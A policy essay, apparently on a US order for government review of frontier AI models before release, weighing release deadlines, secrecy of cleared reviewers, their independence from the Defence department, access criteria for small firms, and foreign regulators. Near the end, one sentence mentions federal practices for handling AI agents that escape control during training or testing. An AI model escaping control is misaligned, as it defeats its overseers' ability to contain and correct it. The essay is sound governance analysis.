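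A related dispute is over when models can be released. De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a legal power and states its basis. A security hawk would object that a dangerous model could then reach the public because the testers were short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes the same weakness in a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, in which developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline, so the review's power to delay a release would depend on the centre's capacity.

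### Does a voluntary scheme owe less openness?

Officials can reasonably say that a company which agrees to a private review has no grounds to complain that it is private. Hickok compares the order unfavourably with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria or keeps records that courts and experts can eventually examine. But regulators in those areas can stop a product, and agencies might hold fewer voluntary consultations if every one had to meet the same standard.

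Lawyers doubt that the scheme will stay voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that its review periods and trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already calls the scheme a licensing system. The law firm Arnold & Porter similarly says of September's White House accord that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

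A company's consent settles only what the government owes that company. The customers and hospitals that will use the model, or suffer attacks from it, haven't agreed to anything. De Mooy suggests attracting developers by letting them advertise that their models completed the review. That would further strengthen the public's claim to know what the review involved, since customers can't interpret the advertisement without that information.

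### Do cleared reviewers stay independent?

Liu's research centres may not need AI companies' money, but they depend on the defence department, the NSA's parent, and she concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". The department has its own interests in the results. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, then kept using Claude while it looked for a replacement. If a centre found an Anthropic model harmless, or dangerously capable, the finding would bear on its sponsor's existing dispute with the company.

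The record of another cleared body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, supports both sides. In a January 2014 report on the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, a majority of its members found that the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and the board could not identify a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. So reviewers with clearances can embarrass an intelligence agency in public without exposing how it works. But in 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

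The 2014 report was possible because the board could publish its own conclusions. Liu's centres would send a classified report to the government, so the public would not learn if the NSA Director overruled them. A rule could make a centre's one-line verdict public whenever the Director departs from it, which would reveal little secret information. Congress could also pay the reviewers through a department that neither writes the benchmark nor buys the models.

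Private auditors are an alternative, but they would depend on a few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent.

### Small developers and foreign governments

A small developer gains most from a public threshold, because it can read one for free and without clearance. Cleared reviewers help it less. They would protect it from a biased test, but it would not know whether to plan for a delay until the result arrived.

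Early access matters to small firms too. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had access to restricted models by August. Liu's second recommendation is that NIST should consult the public and then publish criteria for access. Organisations would need a clear role in protecting critical infrastructure and good enough security. Their access would have to bring a public benefit in proportion to the commercial one, and their use would be logged. A business relationship with the developer would not qualify them. Liu points to a cyber partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without clear membership rules. Its first members came largely from the biggest cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join. Writing the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, far less than the research centres.

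Foreign regulators are harder to include. A British official might see classified results through existing intelligence agreements, but most countries have no such arrangement with the United States. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from giving their models to other governments. Such a restriction would hurt Britain in particular because, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, UK AISI depends on the companies' goodwill.

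Governments can share evaluation methods without sharing the tests themselves. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada and to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security* (2026). On 16 October, the American agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten practices for handling AI agents that escape control during training or testing, including the use of independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Small companies and regulators in other countries can read these practices. Delayed release would be more useful to them because it would give them retired tests to run on their own models.
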